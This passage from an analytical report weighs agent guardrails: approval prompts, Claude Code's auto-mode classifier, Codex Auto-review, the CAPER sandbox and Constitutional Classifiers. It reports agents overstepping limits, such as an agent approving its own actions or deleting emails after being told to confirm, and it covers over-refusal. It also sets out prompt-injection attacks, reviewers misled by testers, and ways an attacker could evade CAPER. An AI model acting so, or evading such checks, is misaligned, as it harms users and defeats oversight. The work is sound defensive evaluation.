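*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison for nine security mechanisms in six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all running on the same language model, GLM-5.2. Each of its 23 tasks, such as repairing bugs and adding features, has attacks planted in its files, tools or services. Automatic checks measured how much of the requested work the agent completed and how many of the attackers' intended effects occurred.

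| Mechanism | Work checks passed: off | On | Attack checks succeeded: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews permission requests | 95.4% | 77.1% | 95.6% | 29.2% |
| Network isolation | 90.9% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% | 99.8% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| Limits on external tools | 73.3% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 54.2% |
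| Limits on file locations | 81.6% | 81.9% | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 100.0% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one agent only) | 85.0% | 83.1% | 26.7% | 23.3% |

The first mechanism is most similar to the classifier in auto mode. A separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the agent's permission requests. In the "off" setting, the agent's software approved them automatically. The review prevented most attack effects but reduced completed work by 18.3 percentage points.

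This loss of work varied greatly between products. In Qwen Code, review reduced the share of work checks passed from 94.6% to 50.0%. In Gemini CLI, it reduced that share only from 96.9% to 94.6%, while attack success fell from 100% to 3.3%. Both products used the same reviewer and underlying model, so the loss must depend partly on how each product requests permission and handles a denial. These results come from only two tasks, repeated ten times in each product, so other work could produce a different pattern.

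Network isolation and read-only mode disrupted legitimate work that needed the capabilities they removed. Of the 162 work checks lost to network isolation, 161 required network access, while the results for local code barely changed. Isolation also increased the agents' total input from 91 million tokens to 129 million, although two of the six agents used fewer. For untrusted projects, the average loss came entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in all 40 trials. The other four agents in the comparison lost no work.

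Each percentage is a share of checks passed, which can make a failed task look like a partial success. In one task, Claude Code had to repair and install a project's dependencies. Network isolation reduced its score from 96% to 76%. In a run that Zhu and colleagues examined, the code passed every local test, but the agent couldn't download the packages the user had asked it to install.

Every task also included an attack, which makes protections look more helpful than they would be in ordinary work. The list of forbidden commands increased completed work by 5.2 points, partly because it prevented attacks that would have put secret signing keys in the agents' reports. A team should repeat the comparison on legitimate tasks without attacks before concluding that a protection doesn't hinder users.

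### How people react

There is little direct evidence of how people react when a guardrail blocks their agent. The available user studies mostly concern chatbots that refuse to answer, so we can use them to choose what to measure in an agent, but not to estimate the values.

For the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 adults in the United States each rate 18 chatbot responses. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When 2 of the 18 responses were refusals, a brief explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When 4 were refusals, an explanation raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

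Better explanations may therefore not make up for frequent false blocks. However, the chatbot in this experiment refused because it lacked information, not because a request seemed dangerous, and the participants had no work at stake. Developers might react more strongly if they face a deadline, or be more patient if they understand the risk.

Offering part of what the user wanted may work better than explaining a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 480 people to evaluate responses to potentially harmful questions. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. An agent could similarly finish the permitted parts of a task and leave only the blocked step for the user. Users' actual motives made almost no difference to their reactions, so a low satisfaction score doesn't show that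 a block was wrong.

Kireyev's study of public chat logs measured behaviour instead of opinions. With one older model, Koala-13B, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. After Kireyev accounted for the content of their prompts, the difference was only 3 points and no longer statistically significant. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the answer. Sessions in which a guardrail blocks something may likewise differ from other sessions in ways unrelated to the block, so a simple comparison of the two can be misleading.

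The effect also depended on who was using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continued use by 7.6 points in general traffic but by 2.9 points in a sample selected for riskier prompts. Users who continue are not necessarily content. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were blank, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request.

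Kireyev's method works only where a model's refusals are inconsistent. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, so predictably that he couldn't estimate the effect precisely. A rule that blocks every command containing a certain phrase is entirely consistent, so the method can't measure how many users it drives away. A team could measure that by switching the rule off in a random half of sessions, if the actions it blocks could do little harm.

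## Do approval prompts protect users?

Asking the user can prevent both false blocks and misses, but only if the user reads the prompt. If it's unclear whether "clean up the repo" covers a force-push, a guardrail can prompt the developer, who knows what she meant. If the action is legitimate, she loses a few seconds, and if it is dangerous, she can refuse. But in a session with 200 actions, spending 30 seconds reviewing each one would take 100 minutes.

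People who have to approve many mostly harmless actions tend to pay less attention over time, which is known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a guardrail that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second may be less safe than it seems, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is probably clicking "approve" out of habit and may approve a malicious action too. On this view, each needless prompt uses up attention that the reviewer will need for a dangerous action.

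### What Claude Code users approve

By default, Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, it reported 97% and did not explain the rise. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but a high rate alone can't prove that. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous action, a perfectly attentive user could approve 99.9% of prompts. A user who rejected 3% would reject 30 of those 1,000 prompts and could still approve the dangerous one. To measure attention, Anthropic would need to know which actions users should have rejected.

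The comparison with plans has a similar problem. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, so we would expect them to argue more about plans, however carefully they read commands. Still, the 39% shows that users don't automatically approve everything Claude Code proposes.

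Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule to skip prompts had one that made shell prompts largely pointless.

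Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines people who turned off prompts for one harmless command with people who turned off every check. Permission checks were bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions, which is a clearer sign of lost protection.

Approval prompts sometimes fail to appear even when the user wants them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that Claude sometimes approved actions itself under the "Needs approval" setting, in one case creating an email draft, without notifying the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a safety researcher told another agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway. She had only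 given the agent an instruction, whereas an approval prompt holds the action until the user answers.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

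The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic published the totals and how many commands only one of the two stopped. The other counts come from subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

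The testers would have been little help as a second check after the classifier. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, they stopped only 6, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. Approval fatigue may explain the testers' decline, but it can't explain why they approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on. Testers who click quickly also see more prompts and may have been less careful from the start, which may account for part of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

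A vendor ran the study on its own product and published it to support making that product the default. The testers were working on unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own to lose. Approving a suspicious command is less reckless in a disposable environment than on a company's production database. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 82.2% of surveyed software practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would stop a dangerous command in their own work.

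Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers in the study rejected harmless commands, or how often the classifier would have blocked such commands in the same sessions. Its published false-positive rate of 0.4% comes from its employees' traffic, so it can't supply either figure.

Stakes and familiarity would need to have a very large effect to close a gap of 75 percentage points. The result is good evidence that the classifier misses fewer obvious dangers than people clicking through prompts in a setting like this one. It is much weaker evidence about how the classifier compares with careful reviewers. In March, Anthropic itself wrote that replacing careful approval of every action with the classifier was arguably a regression.

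### Harm in flagged sessions

The flagged production sessions that Anthropic reviewed are closer to ordinary work. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had lower rates of unrequested harm at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

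These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the pipeline flags in each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flags 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall, despite its lower percentage. This could happen if the pipeline often flagged dangerous attempts that the classifier had already blocked. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or what share of all sessions they were.

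Anthropic reports no comparison of the model's grades with human judgements. Random grading errors would probably make the two modes look more alike, but errors that depend on the mode could create a difference. For example, manual sessions will appear to contain less unrequested harm if the grader counts clicking "approve" as explicitly requesting an action than if it doesn't.

The users may also differ, since auto mode was optional in May and June and people who chose it may have had more experience or safer projects. Auto mode could also look worse than it is, because it lets the agent work for longer, which gives it more chances to do harm in each session. Anthropic could address most of these problems by randomly assigning the mode to willing users and having people grade a random sample of all their sessions. Until then, the comparison gives modest support to the tester study.

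### What independent studies add

Developers' accounts also suggest that they don't always read approval prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permissions, and of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee recalled that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". People probably overstate how careful they are in such surveys.

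*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully checked the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review is a poor substitute for checking actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

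Developers who knew about problems with agents weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents will be enough, though it doesn't show that knowing about them makes people careless.

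Users check some requests more carefully than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 21% of developers often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often let them access the internet and outside tools without close review. An agent could therefore send data to the wrong place through an ordinary-looking web request that the user doesn't check closely.

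Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used logs instead of self-reports to study a related task, the review of code submitted by agents. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten submissions. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify both more approvals and fewer comments.

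In Yan's experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false-negative rate of about 40% and a false-positive rate of about 6%.

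This is much better than the testers did in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an everyday action in plain language, though like the testers they had nothing real at stake. Some of their approvals were arguably reasonable. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, participants stopped about 68% of the unrequested actions. They were most protective of what the assistant shared publicly, and only seven let it post that they were travelling.

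Reducing the number of prompts didn't by itself make people more careful. Another 35 participants first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts. When a prompt concerned an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. Every group reported a high sense of control, including the group that set rules, which stopped the fewest unrequested actions, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor test of whether prompts protect them.

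### From approving to interrupting

With experience, some users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this change in Claude Code. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users.

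Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It attributes the rise in automatic approval to growing trust, but also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been changing a setting they never wanted. The study doesn't show that the new strategy is as safe as manual approval.

Most interruptions may have little to do with safety. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a bad or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Interruptions can also come too late. An agent can delete a database before the developer finishes reading the command, whereas a developer who stops an hour of misguided editing after ten minutes has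 lost little.

### Decisions worth a person's attention

Human review still makes sense for decisions that are few, consequential and easy to understand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Impact depends partly on whether someone can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should include this information and explain how to recover. Deleting a file that the developer can restore in seconds shouldn't trigger the same prompt as deleting the only copy.

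The person also needs enough information to judge an action's effect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is routinely used to delete old build files and recompile a program. Its effect depends on instructions stored in the project, so the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. When the language models tested in the paper were given only the command's text, they blocked both the safe and dangerous versions. A person who sees only the command has the same problem. A useful prompt would list the files the command will delete or, for a force-push, the colleagues' changes it will overwrite.

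The *Singapore Consensus* describes Google DeepMind's warning about attacks that deliberately cause approval fatigue in reviewers or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. The facts in an approval prompt should come from the tool call and trusted records, because if the agent writes its own summary, an attacker who has misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer.

A team can check whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting incorrect proposals that the system will block even if someone approves them. If reviewers approve most of these, the approval step adds delay but little protection. The team should also count the legitimate proposals they reject, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting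 everything.

The shop doesn't need a person to approve a $12 refund for a parcel the courier has recorded as lost, but an employee should approve a $180 refund that a customer says a manager promised. The prompt should show the order, the amount, the customer's claim and the absence of any such promise in the staff notes. The employee can then call the manager before approving the refund.

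## How can a guardrail interrupt less without missing more?

Nobody can review every command that a coding agent runs overnight, so the guardrail has to allow or block most of them without human review. How strict it should be depends on how much harm results from wrongly blocking a command and from wrongly allowing one.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful action through, and C_block the cost of stopping a legitimate one. Blocking is a mistake only if the action is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. The expected cost of allowing the action is p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

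p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose a harmful action would take a developer 600 minutes to repair. If a false block wastes one minute of her time, the guardrail should block any action with more than a 1/601 chance of being harmful, or about 0.17%. If a false block wastes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 30/630, or about 4.8%. A team that reduces the time lost to each false block can therefore use stricter checks. If the developer could instead undo the harm in ten minutes, the threshold with one-minute false blocks would be 1/11, or about 9%, and the guardrail could let many more actions through.

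The harm from a false block includes the chance that the user switches the guardrail off. OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in a code-review agent because people bypass defences that are slow or noisy. Suppose each false block takes one minute of the user's time and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that the user disables a guardrail that would later have prevented two 600-minute accidents. That chance adds 1.2 minutes to the expected time lost per false block and raises the threshold for blocking from 0.17% to about 0.37%.

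To use the formula directly, a team needs a reliable estimate of p, which a yes-or-no classifier doesn't provide. The team can still compare several versions of the guardrail on labelled cases by adding up the harm and disruption from each version's errors.

Some harms are hard to measure in minutes of a developer's time, such as a leaked customer database, which harms people who never used the agent. If the team gives the leak an enormous weight, the threshold falls almost to zero and the guardrail blocks anything remotely similar. A narrow ban can be more practical. By August 2026, Anthropic had put data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, in a category that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude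 Code also never automatically approves commands it recognises as deleting critical directories, although users can turn off the approval prompt for these commands in the mode that bypasses permissions.

### What auto mode checks

In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March 2026, most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, and any narrow commands the user has already permitted. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, since the developer can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and operations on files outside the project.

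Auto mode suspends user rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule permitting every Python command. Under such rules, the commands that could do the most damage would skip the check. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of these rules is inevitably incomplete.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. So if the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the job's number from a query or made it up.

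When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the classifier became worse at judging overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Including the user's messages reduces false blocks because they show what the user authorised, but the classifier can also misread them as consent.

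The classifier works in two stages. In the fast stage, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same information more carefully in the reasoning stage and makes the final decision. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so Claude Code can reuse most of the computation from the fast stage.

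### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic published these results for the fast stage alone and for both stages together:

| Test set | Cases | Type of error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Legitimate actions blocked (FPR) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed (FNR) | 6.6% | 17% |
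| Synthetic attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed (FNR) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage greatly reduces false blocks, but it can only increase misses. It never sees the actions that the fast stage allowed, so it can't catch any of the dangerous ones among them. It can, however, wrongly release dangerous actions that the fast stage flagged. If the fast stage flags a share r₁ of dangerous actions and the reasoning stage upholds a share r₂ of those flags, then

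combined recall = r₁ × r₂

The two stages have a combined recall of r₁ × r₂, where r₁ is the share of dangerous actions that the first stage flags and r₂ is the share of those flagged actions that the reasoning stage blocks. The combined recall therefore can't exceed r₁. For the overeager actions, r₁ is 93.4% and the combined recall is 83%, so r₂ is about 89%. This means the reasoning stage allowed about 11% of the dangerous actions it received and, by the same calculation, about 95% of the legitimate ones.

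The cost rule can show whether this trade is worthwhile. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous and Anthropic's rates apply. The reasoning stage would release about 8,090 legitimate actions and 10 dangerous ones, so about 0.13% of the released actions would be dangerous. This is below the 0.17% threshold for one-minute false blocks, so releasing them is the better choice. If 1,000 actions were dangerous instead, about 1.3% of the released actions would be dangerous. A team that loses one minute to each false block would then do better to block everything the fast stage flags, while a team that loses 30 minutes would do better to keep the reasoning stage.

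These calculations are rough because they depend on only 52 overeager actions. The 95% confidence interval around the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 29%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guardrail misjudged whether the user had consented, which may help explain why the reasoning stage adds misses. To release a legitimate action that looks dangerous, the reasoning stage has to find evidence that the user wanted it. But it can also find weak evidence for an action the user didn't want, such as their earlier approval of a similar one.

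### Making a false block cheaper

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Anthropic says a false block therefore leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. If so, the delay is closer to one minute than to 30, but Anthropic doesn't report how long the retries take or how often they succeed. Davidovich and colleagues observed workarounds that show how much effort recovery can take, although their agents received only ordinary error messages.

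Auto mode asks the user to step in after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If it has no way to ask, the process ends. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, three legitimate actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times if the errors were independent. Three denials in a row therefore suggest that the agent is persisting with something dangerous or that the classifier is repeating the same mistake, and a person can help in either case.

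The limit of 20 is less precise, because an agent that never attempts anything dangerous would still reach 20 false blocks after an average of 5,000 legitimate actions. A very long overnight run could end from false blocks alone.

Auto mode warns the agent about suspected prompt injections in tool results but still passes on the content. When an agent delegates a task to another agent, known as a subagent, the classifier checks the task before the subagent starts and can refuse it. When the subagent returns, the classifier reviews its actions, and if they look suspicious, it only adds a warning to the results. A mistaken warning has almost no effect on the user, but relying on warnings leaves the decision to an agent that the attacker may already have misled.

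### Local policy and better information

Anthropic writes most of the classifier's prompt, including the instructions for judging consent. Users can edit three parts: what the classifier should trust, what it should block, and which exceptions it should allow. By default, it trusts only the code repository in use. More than 20 rules block actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, disabling logs and running code from unfamiliar repositories. The exceptions are narrow. For example, one lets the agent install software packages the project already lists.

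Adding a company's own storage service to the trusted list prevents recurring false blocks, but it may also make it easier for a misled agent to put confidential files there. The company should therefore trust only the storage areas it needs, not everything the provider hosts.

Changing the threshold reduces either unnecessary interruptions or missed dangers at the expense of the other, but better information can reduce both. For example, `git reset --hard` is much less dangerous when a developer has no uncommitted work to lose. Auto mode now shows the classifier the repository's status before such a command. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

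Anthropic made these changes in response to Apollo Research's attacks. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false blocks, but they should prevent some, since a routine push to a private repository is easier to recognise as harmless when the classifier's input shows that the repository is private.

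This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the classifier worse. A repository's status is a short fact that the software looks up itself, whereas the agent's explanation may contain the misunderstanding that led to the dangerous action.

### Reviewing only requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex relies more on fixed limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent starts without network access, and when it runs on the user's computer, it can typically change only the current workspace. Within those limits, it can work without asking. *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends requests to exceed those limits to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user.

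Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Of the remaining 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720. Across sessions, they report roughly 200 times fewer stops than with manual approval, but warn that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's settings.

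The two products make different choices about what to check and when to stop:

| | Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | All except safe tools, permitted commands and edits within the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary or use tools that need approval |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus tool results and the agent's visible updates |
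| Limit on denials | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user, or ends the process if it can't | Interrupts the turn |

Codex's reviewer receives tool results, so it can identify where the agent found a job's number. It can also run read-only checks when information is missing, although it rarely does. But tool results may also expose the reviewer, as well as the agent, to instructions that an attacker plants in a web page. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, but they don't say how.

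Codex's limit suits long tasks better because it depends on the recent rate of denials. Ten false blocks spread over 5,000 reviews wouldn't trigger it, whereas auto mode counts every denial in the session toward its limit.

Codex also limits each user override to a single retry of one exact action, chosen from the last ten denied, so a mistaken override can't become a standing permission. The reviewer checks the action again with the user's approval as context, and it can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

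When many routine requests need review, OpenAI recommends fixing the sandbox before changing the reviewer. A developer might let the agent write to one scratch directory or run a project's tests with `cargo test`, but not let it run every command that begins with `python`.

Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved in a sample of internal sessions. Some of the 0.9% it denied may have been dangerous actions that users should not have approved. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or external uploads, but only 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and altered data. The researchers say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that they often agreed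 with it. The lower figure may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful as well as mistakes by the reviewer.

These tests reveal little about damage inside the sandbox, because actions that stay within it never reach the reviewer. An agent could overwrite a developer's unfinished code in the workspace without requesting permission. *Shall We Approve?*, which compares ways of approving shell commands, leaves out Codex partly because most of the harms in the paper's tests would never have reached the reviewer.

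### Running the command before deciding

*Shall We Approve?* also introduces CAPER (October 2026), a system from Singapore Management University that judges a command by its effects. CAPER finds out what a command such as `make clean && make` will do by running it in a container, an isolated environment that CAPER can restore to its earlier state.

1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command without network access and records which files the command reads and changes, which connections it attempts, and what it prints. CAPER withholds the output from the agent for now.
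3. A program reduces this record to a short report, typically 0.9 kilobytes instead of 62.5. For one script that supposedly checked a project's dependencies, the report showed that it had read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task. If it approves the command, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

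An approved command runs only once, so a ten-minute build doesn't take twenty.

The researchers tested CAPER on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development requests that can lead to harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. They also built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a false block.

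| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | SABER tasks completed safely | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same approver model. Neither model came from Anthropic, so the results don't show the error rates of auto mode as users normally run it. The researchers also ran each task only once.

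CAPER disrupted users' work on SABER more than the 1.0% figure for safe twins suggests. In the researchers' own software, the share of tasks completed safely fell by almost nine percentage points compared with no approval. The share in which the agent refused or paused before doing harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Some of these stops were presumably right, because every SABER task contains a danger. But the share of tasks that ended with no harm, no safe completion and no safe refusal also rose, from about 14% to 26%. CAPER seems to have turned many harmful outcomes into unfinished work, which is an improvement, though the user still has to finish the job.

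The hidden-harm tasks show more clearly what the report contributes. The researchers gave the same approver different information:

| What the approver saw | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
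| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Giving the approver more of the conversation made it stricter but no better at distinguishing dangerous commands from similar safe ones. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm but not false blocks, probably because a model that is unsure what a tool will do tends to refuse. Providing the observed effects removed most of that uncertainty.

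The approver did best when it wasn't shown the conversation, but this may be specific to this test. The tools destroyed files that no user had asked them to touch, so the approver didn't need to know much about the request. But if a user asks an agent to delete an old database, only the conversation shows that the deletion is legitimate.

Running the command in a sandbox first adds little delay. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it. The sandbox added about half a second for each approved command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one. The language-model cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

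CAPER's main practical limit is that it can undo changes only inside the container. It can't recall an email or a payment, so the shop couldn't use it to test a refund. The network also has to stay off, or nearly off, while the command runs, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests this restriction kept agents from doing a lot of their work. The researchers suggest allowing approved sites, such as those that host software packages, because anything a command downloads from them stays in the container.

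An attacker could also write a tool that detects the test and does nothing harmful until later, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. The benchmarks don't include attackers who adapt to CAPER in these ways.

### Reducing refusals and computing cost by redesign

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard a chatbot's conversations, not an agent's actions, but the company has published results for several versions. The classifiers block information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and language models use it to generate training examples.

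*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a first prototype that put security far ahead of convenience. People spent more than 3,000 estimated hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions, and no one succeeded. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

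In their redesign, Sharma and colleagues described many more kinds of permitted content, made the training examples more varied, reset the blocking thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers to save computing power. They chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives within set limits on three collections of chat prompts. This method doesn't require estimating how much harm a chemical weapon would do, but someone still has to decide how many false blocks are tolerable.

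The redesigned system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, but it covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype covered all four kinds. When Sharma and colleagues applied the new method to the original constitution, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 44%. Refusals increased more for questions about chemistry, so chemists and students were affected more than the average user.

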